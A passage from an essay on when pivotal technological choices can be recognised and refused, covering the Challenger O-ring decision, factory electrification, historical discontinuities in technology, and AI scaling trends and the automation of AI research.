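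Sakharov's judgement counts most strongly against the majority's proposal, under which the United States would have abstained on its own. Fermi and Rabi had instead proposed a pledge that other countries would be invited to join and that test detection would help to enforce. Truman never offered Stalin such a pledge. It might have held for more than three years, or Stalin might have quickly rejected it.

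## The Challenger launch, 1986

Unlike Roosevelt, who never set a date for deciding whether to use the atomic bomb, NASA, the American space agency, set a decision date for every space shuttle flight. About two weeks before each launch, it held a Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were fit to fly, much as a company might present a safety case, and successive levels of NASA managers endorsed the certificates. A management team then stayed on call and could postpone the launch. On 27 January 1986, the team postponed the launch of the shuttle Challenger because of crosswinds. Challenger flew the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

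President Reagan appointed William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to lead an inquiry. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* has one chapter on the evening before the launch and another on the history of the part that failed, a joint in the right booster rocket.

### The joint

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster's motor as four steel cases, and crews at the launch site in Florida stacked them. NASA called the three connections between the cases field joints. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the rim of the upper case, called the tang, slid into a slot in the lower case, called the clevis, and 177 steel pins held the two together. The fuel inside burned at about 5,800°F, and only putty and two rubber O-rings kept the gas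 from escaping through each joint.

At ignition, the gas was supposed to push on the putty and compress the air behind it. The air would then press the first O-ring into the gap between the tang and the clevis. If the first ring failed, the second would seal the gap. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

In 1977 engineers tested a case by filling it with water at one and a half times the motor's pressure. They had expected the pressure to close the joint, but it bent the tang and clevis apart by as much as 0.052 inches. The first O-ring therefore had to seal a gap that was opening, and the second could lose contact with the metal.

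Cold made this worse, because cold rubber is slow to spring back. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and drew the plates apart about as fast as a real joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol expected the second ring to be a reliable backup only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

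### How damage became normal

Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the joint design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol doubted the measurements. When the shuttle first flew, in April 1981, the joint had larger O-rings and thicker shims but the same basic design, and the damage began on the second flight.

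| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into the first ring of a field joint | Left it out of the next flight's reviews |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, a similar seal lower down | Accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints and heated a second ring | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
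| April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the second had lost 0.032 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| October 1985, at 75°F | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints | Left it out of the next flight's top-level review |

The 1984 decision relied on a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in the test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%, though the joint's designers had not allowed for any erosion. A year later a ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation had assumed the first ring would seal, and this one had not.

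Engineers blamed the leak test, in which crews pumped air between the two rings after assembly. At low pressure, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Thiokol and NASA therefore raised the pressure in stages to 200 pounds per square inch, which was enough to blow holes in the putty. Those holes focused the burning gas on the O-rings. Before the pressure was raised, one flight in nine had field-joint damage, and afterwards more than half did. Both organisations knew about the side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

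The formal safeguards weakened in the same way. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a part without a dependable backup. The shuttle's rules required a backup, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver the following March, less than a week before the next flight. Managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases. The launch constraint of July 1985 was supposed to stop flights until somebody solved the problem or explained why it would not recur, but Mulloy could waive it himself, and the officials above Marshall did not know it existed. Five days before Challenger flew, staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had requested the closure while he was still working on the repair. He told Rogers that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

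On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He warned that if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had in April, it would be "a jump ball" whether it held, and people could die. Thiokol set up a task force in August. In October, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report on the task force's progress with the word "HELP!" He came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the task force this, but later admitted that he had said it "not to the right people".

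### The evening of 27 January

That afternoon Ebeling learned that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F overnight, and he called his colleagues together. By 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol was suggesting to Marshall that the launch wait until noon or the afternoon. The two sides arranged a longer call, which began at about 8:45 that evening.

Boisjoly argued that cold would make the O-rings hard and slow to seal, so the first ring might fail after the second had stopped being a dependable backup. His main evidence came from the flight of January 1985, the coldest so far. He had inspected its boosters and found the grease between the rings black "just like coal" over about 80 degrees of arc in one joint and 110 in another. But somebody pointed out that gas had also passed the rings in October, at 75°F. When others on the call pressed him to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said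 he couldn't. Since the autumn, he had been trying to get more data on how the rubber recovered.

Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy thought the data gave no new reason to stop. At some point that night he also complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. While the engineers were asking to wait for a warmer day, Mulloy was thinking about how the rule would affect every later launch in cold weather.

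Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the sketches and photographs again and stopped when they saw they were persuading nobody. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could still seal after losing far more rubber than any field joint had yet lost, and that the second ring would be in position if the first failed. Kilminster read this out at about 11 p.m. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

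Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "the roles kind of switched". His engineers were now trying to prove that the joint would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any such proof would have been wrong, since five of the six field joints held the next morning. Nobody had enough data to prove the joint either safe or unsafe at 31°F, the forecast for launch time, so the result depended on which side had to prove its case.

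Thiokol's earlier approvals also counted against its engineers. After the coldest flight, the company had told NASA that the next one might suffer the same damage and that this was acceptable. Now it was citing that damage as a reason not to launch.

### What the missing flights showed

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. On the call, both sides looked only at the seven flights with damage or signs of heat in the field joints. The coldest of these had the most affected O-rings, but the warmest had two, so temperature seemed to make little difference. They left out the undamaged flights, which were also evidence about whether temperature mattered.

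With those flights included, the pattern is plain. All four flights at 63°F or below had trouble, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected ones is

*7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003*

or about one in 300.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did the full analysis in 1989. They took the 23 flights from which NASA had recovered the boosters and used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, in this case temperature. They estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% probability of catastrophic field-joint failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. W. H. Cherry reprints their introduction in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, and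 wonders whether people would have read even the incomplete chart correctly if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

The 13% estimate is an extrapolation, because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of the forecast temperature. That uncertainty was part of Lund's original case for waiting. If the estimate is right, Challenger was likely to survive, and managers could then have cited a flight at 31°F the next time somebody worried about the cold.

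### Drift or gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan summarises the best-known explanation of these events in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report had seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She had expected to find misconduct, but after working through an archive of more than 200,000 documents, she concluded that the launch was a mistake.

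Vaughan calls the process that led to the launch the normalization of deviance. Each time the boosters came back damaged, engineers and managers first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then analysed it, fixed what looked like a local cause and reclassified the damage as acceptable. They judged the next case against this new standard. Everyone expected some damage because the shuttle was reusable and unprecedented, and many flights came back with none. Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the second ring's performance in the first 0.17 seconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in ordinary weather.

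The rival reading is that managers knew the danger and took a chance because they were behind schedule. NASA wanted 24 flights a year, partly to earn money by carrying commercial satellites. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that schedules and costs had come before safety, and accepted that Congress had added to the pressure. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

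The two sides also disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. Vaughan says the managers followed NASA's procedures. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought the head of Marshall's shuttle office might have violated policy by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. NASA also required launch constraints to be reported to levels above Marshall.

Vaughan's account fits the years from 1981 to 1985 better than the view that managers knowingly gambled, because they had calculations, however poor, showing that the odds were good. On the last evening, Hardy consulted several of his advisers while Thiokol was off the line, and none of them disagreed with him. But her account explains less well why Thiokol's managers abandoned their engineers' advice within half an hour of hearing that their customer disliked it. Mason denied that the remarks from Marshall had much effect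 on him. Vaughan thinks schedule pressure mattered, but that it shaped what people regarded as reasonable before they weighed their options. If she is right, punishing reckless managers would not have prevented the accident. In 2003, after NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank, a piece hit the shuttle Columbia's wing, and another seven people died.

### Where to say no

The launch decision does well on three of the four tests but is weak on recognition. Few people controlled it, because Hardy would not have overruled Thiokol and four of Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch by repeating what Lund had already said. They could realistically have said no, since NASA had postponed the same flight for wind that day. The effect of going ahead was permanent. Recognition is weaker because, although everyone on the call knew there was a choice, the senior officials who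 gave the final approval had not heard about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy telephoned one of them at about 11:30 that night to discuss rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters, and did not mention the O-rings. The launch director later said he would not have launched if he had known that the minimum temperature should be 53°F.

Postponing the launch would have saved the crew that day but left the joint unrepaired. If NASA had then flown 24 times in a year, always at 60°F and with a 2% risk each time, the chance of losing at least one shuttle would have been 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. Many flights would have been warmer and safer, but how much of the benefit of postponing would have lasted still depended on whether it led to a new design.

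Rejecting the booster design would have caused the least disruption in the autumn of 1977. Marshall's chief engineer for the boosters wanted to correct it that September, when the factory had not finished machining some of the cases and no crew or satellite was waiting. But his only evidence was early test results that Thiokol disputed. The choice was easiest to see on 27 January 1986, when the question was explicit and had a deadline, but by then the engineers had one evening to overturn years of approvals.

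The best opportunity came between the two, on 19 August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a full history of the damage to the seals. The Rogers Commission judged that history detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The presentation recommended faster work on the seals but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Nobody suggested grounding the fleet, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology, and the next shuttle took off eight days later.

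## Electrification, and how often technology has jumped

Thousands of owners switched American factories from steam to electric power over more than forty years, one building at a time. Unlike the Challenger launch, the change had no set date and no short list of people who could stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, compare it to electricity.

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). The economist Robert Solow had said in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that someone could have said the same about electric motors in 1900.

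### Why factories gained so late

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory was built around its shafts. One engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

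Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. The last stage was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. A few manufacturers used it before 1900, but it became the most common method only in the 1920s.

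*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the power that drove factory machinery at the end of the 1880s. Devine's figures show the share rising from less than 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Productivity growth came more abruptly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, when growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

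Owners who thought of electricity as a way to save fuel had little reason to hurry. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of a product. The saving was at most about 0.75% of total cost, too little to justify scrapping a working factory.

The larger gain came from rearranging the work. Without overhead shafts, owners could place machines in the order they were used and run cranes above them. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories and extend them without stopping production. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Engineers therefore knew about the main benefit some twenty years before it appeared in the national figures.

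To get that benefit, manufacturers had to change much more than the motor. Toolmakers still built most machines to run from belts. In 1904 an engineer called for "a complete re-design", but a 1928 textbook reported only a trend in that direction. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as shared motors, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand rather than a group's average. And factories needed cheap power from outside. The share of their motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to replace. The investment boom of the 1920s let firms build new ones designed around electric wiring.

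David points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after adoption passes the halfway mark. In a simple version of the algebra, a share *s* of production uses a method that cuts costs by a fraction *c*. Average cost is then 1 − *cs* of what it was, and productivity grows each year by about

*c × (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − cs)*

If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, *s* rises fastest at one half. The denominator is still shrinking then, so growth peaks slightly later. American factories passed the halfway mark at about the right time to explain the surge in growth. But the electric share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s, with little extra growth, and by only 25 in the 1920s, when the surge came. The spread of motors cannot explain the surge unless the later motors were used differently, and the change from group to unit drive suggests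 that they were.

Some of the surge had nothing to do with electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and had more reason to save labour.

David himself warns against using the dynamo's timeline to predict the computer's. When a critic objected that computing had become cheaper much faster than electricity had, he replied that the pace depends on how hard it is to change everything around the new technology.

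### The choices that lasted

People at the time expected electric motors to change society, though some expected the opposite of what happened. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, reports early hopes that small motors would end the dominance of centralised industry and revive craft workshops. Instead, engineers were soon describing unusually large factories. A few choices shaped the outcome for a long time, and contemporaries recognised some much better than others.

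The most dramatic decision in electrification was the choice of current. Edison's stations supplied direct current, which was expensive to send over long distances. In May 1893 the directors of the Cataract Construction Company, which was building a large power station at Niagara Falls, chose alternating current. Lord Kelvin, the eminent physicist who led their advisory commission, had just cabled them that this would be a gigantic mistake. So a few people made the decision, knowing what was at stake, and they would have had his support if they had refused. After the station opened in 1895, other utilities increasingly supplied alternating current. But a refusal would probably not have lasted, because Westinghouse was already selling alternating-current motors and every company that wanted to send power a long way had the same problem with direct current.

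Japan's electricity grid is still divided between two frequencies because of two local purchases made in the 1890s. Tokyo's electric company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Nobody treated these purchases as a decision for the country. After the earthquake of 2011 shut down power stations in the east, the west could send only a little electricity to help.

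In the United States, the lasting choices about ownership and regulation were linked. Samuel Insull, the president of Chicago's Commonwealth Edison, merged small utilities into one large system. In 1898 he told the industry's national association that states should regulate prices and, in return, protect utilities from competition. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate utilities in 1907, and most other states followed within about ten years. David and Wright say such changes largely freed utilities from control by town governments and helped holding companies that ran regional networks attract investment. From about 1914, the real price of power fell substantially. Congress acted against the largest holding companies in 1935, but private companies under state commissions still supply most American customers.

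The legislators knew they were deciding about monopoly, prices and the power of city politicians. They were less likely to see that cheap electricity from regional networks would help change how factories were designed, so their choice only partly passes the first of the four tests. Each legislature was fairly small and could have refused, as some did for years, but no single state settled the matter for the country.

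Electrification as a whole fails the first two tests. Nobody recognised a moment for deciding whether factories should electrify, and no small group controlled whether they did. An owner could refuse, and one shoe factory in Maine still ran its line shafts from an electric motor until 1962, but this did not delay anyone else. Electrification clearly passes only the fourth test, because it was permanent. Someone in 1907 who wanted to influence how electricity would reach industry would have had more leverage over a state utility bill than over any manufacturer, if they could guess that the bill mattered.

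### Counting the jumps

Electrification suggests that technological change is gradual and the atomic bomb suggests that it is sudden, but neither example shows how common each pattern is. AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, wanted a starting estimate of how likely AI is to leap ahead of its past trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count how often technologies had made such leaps.

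The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it came:

*size of jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier yearly progress) − years since the last data point*

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Where a trend had grown by a steady percentage, the researchers compared percentages instead. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged, subjectively, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to plainly break from it.

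Of 38 trends examined in about 21 areas, 12 (32%) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
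| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | About 350 for weapons |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
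| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are by far the largest jump in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Yet the paper found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper, so the size of a jump depends heavily on what one measures. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and the paper calculates that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

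The size of a jump also depends on the curve one draws through the past. On a curve that assumes ships grew at a steady percentage rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that follows this acceleration, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. AI could produce a similar surprise if models improve steadily but become useful for a job only when they make few enough mistakes.

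The sample was not random, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They describe their cases as "heavily skewed" towards jumps, so the 32% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of these might pass the stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50.

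Many famous inventions did not produce a clear jump. Penicillin caused none in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. After the printing press, Europe's book production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, so the main change was in the rate of growth. Grace found that jumps and changes in growth rate often happen together. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one such change. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come.

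The study contains little direct evidence about AI. Only two of its trends, chess programs and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The image recognition trend covered only two years before AlexNet, the 2012 program that drew wide attention to neural networks. A bigger problem is that the study measures jumps in years of progress. If a capability doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A one-year jump would not count, though in *AI 2027* a two-month lead is enough to sway the committee. The study suggests that a century-long jump is unlikely in any given trend, but the jumps that matter between rival AI companies are much smaller.

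### Jumps without decisions, and decisions without jumps

A leap in capability, an upheaval in world politics and a series of government decisions can each happen without the others, though the atomic bomb brought all three within a few years.

The superconductor discovered in 1987 was a jump in capability. Physicists had taken 75 years to raise the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts from about 4 degrees above absolute zero to around 30, and a year later the new material worked above 90. Nobody had to decide whether the world should have it, and daily life hardly changed. Most hospital scanners still use older superconductors, which must be kept much colder.

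The social effect of electrification jumped in American manufacturing in the 1920s. Output per unit of labour and capital grew more than five times as fast as before, but practical electric motors had been on sale since 1885, and no person or committee ordered the change.

In 1893, the owners of a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose a power system, a decision that involved neither kind of jump. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske offered direct current to turn the usual shafts. S. B. Paine, a salesman for General Electric, proposed 17 alternating-current motors on the ceiling, each driving its own group of machines. The motors would not give off sparks in air full of lint, and they would take up no floor space. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive. They had a clear choice and could easily have said no, but the motors were already on the market, and the surge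 in productivity was more than 25 years away.

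## Scaling trends and the automation of AI research

AI companies measure their progress far more closely than mill owners did. Clear leaps in those measurements would provide obvious occasions to ask whether to continue, but if progress is smooth, someone has to decide when to ask. The curves are smoothest for prediction error, which users never see. They are hardest to interpret for the use of AI in AI research, where a decision to stop would matter most.

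### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's average error falls as its developers use more computing power, more data or a larger model. For a language model the error, called the loss, measures how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss followed a simple rule over a very wide range:

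*loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05*

Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text did better with the same computing power. Loss still fell smoothly as computing power grew, and companies came to rely on the trend. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

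But users want finished work, and the loss is a poor guide to whether a model can produce it. If a task has 50 steps, the model must get every step right, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then its chance of success is its reliability per step raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Longest task with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
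| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | about 60% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 690 steps |

Between 90% and 99%, the model goes from nearly useless to useful, even though its error rate falls steadily. Real models may do better than the table suggests because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes, or worse because one early misunderstanding can spoil everything after it. The table still shows how steady improvement can look sudden to someone who needs the whole job finished.

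In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose sharply. If they were right, a company could finish a training run and find an ability that nobody had forecast. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered that the scoring produced most of these sudden gains. Arithmetic scores jump if an examiner gives credit only for a completely correct sum, but improve steadily if the examiner counts the wrong digits. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

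Later work supported parts of both views. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that developers could sometimes predict such a leap by giving smaller models extra training on the task. Their method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the smaller ones. The computing power used in frontier training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year, so the method gave at most a year's warning.

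### Longer tasks and more frequent models

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran models on the same tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

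METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for newer models, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and considers whether a new training method had caused a temporary burst. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR soon afterwards, forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

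The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also don't represent equal advances. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

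Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks beyond METR's tasks. Epoch's researchers fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The researchers attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

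Companies also release models more often. OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but in 2025 alone it released GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the same year. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 followed in under three months, and that Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, two months after that. Each release is a small go/no-go decision, because a company that cancels one makes its customers wait two or three months for the next model and keeps nearly everything it learned.

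### The large pieces

Some parts of AI development depend on large, distinct decisions. A big pretraining run uses many chips for weeks or months, and data centres take longer to build and cost more. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres. Identifiable people made that decision at a known time and could have declined. But a company can use the same data centre to train a new model, run experiments or serve customers, so approving its construction doesn't determine how the company will use it.

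A new training method can change the pace of the whole field, but one developer's decision to withhold it may not delay the others for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the developers reward the ones that work. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model and an account of its method. Other laboratories were close enough behind OpenAI that withholding o1 would probably have delayed such models by only months.

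The large runs can also use only a small share of a company's computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and development. They estimated that the final training runs of released models took perhaps a tenth of that $5 billion, and that nearly all the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A company that postpones its next large run can therefore keep using about nine-tenths of its research computing, including the experiments that lead to most new methods. This is one argument for compute caps that cover experiments as well as final runs.

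### From code completion to research

Most of the people who run those experiments now work through AI. In 2021 GitHub's Copilot suggested the next few lines of code, which programmers accepted or ignored. By 2025 programmers could hand a whole task to an agent, a model that edits files, runs tests and tries again when something fails. In 2026 models wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24.

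That does not make research eight times faster. If coding took half of a researcher's week and became eight times faster, the same work would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, making the researcher 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, ran several standard economic models and found more than a twofold gain from coding agents in every one, provided the new code was as good as the old. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had questioned that condition in 2025, arguing that making code easier to produce encourages people to write a lot of code with very little value.

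In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone it set itself, an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's count, its agents already did three days of work for every day its human researchers did.

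Independently measuring how much AI speeds up programmers has become harder as they have come to depend on it. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial but judged the results unreliable, mainly because more and more programmers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to decline.

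Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Anthropic staff reported a twofold productivity gain with Opus 4.6 and a fourfold gain with Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the actual gain from Mythos was closer to 1.6 times, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff were answering and how long they spent on it.

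### Twice as fast

METR then tried to measure the result directly inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

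The public part of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale so that researchers can follow progress after models have mastered the older tests. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's version grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

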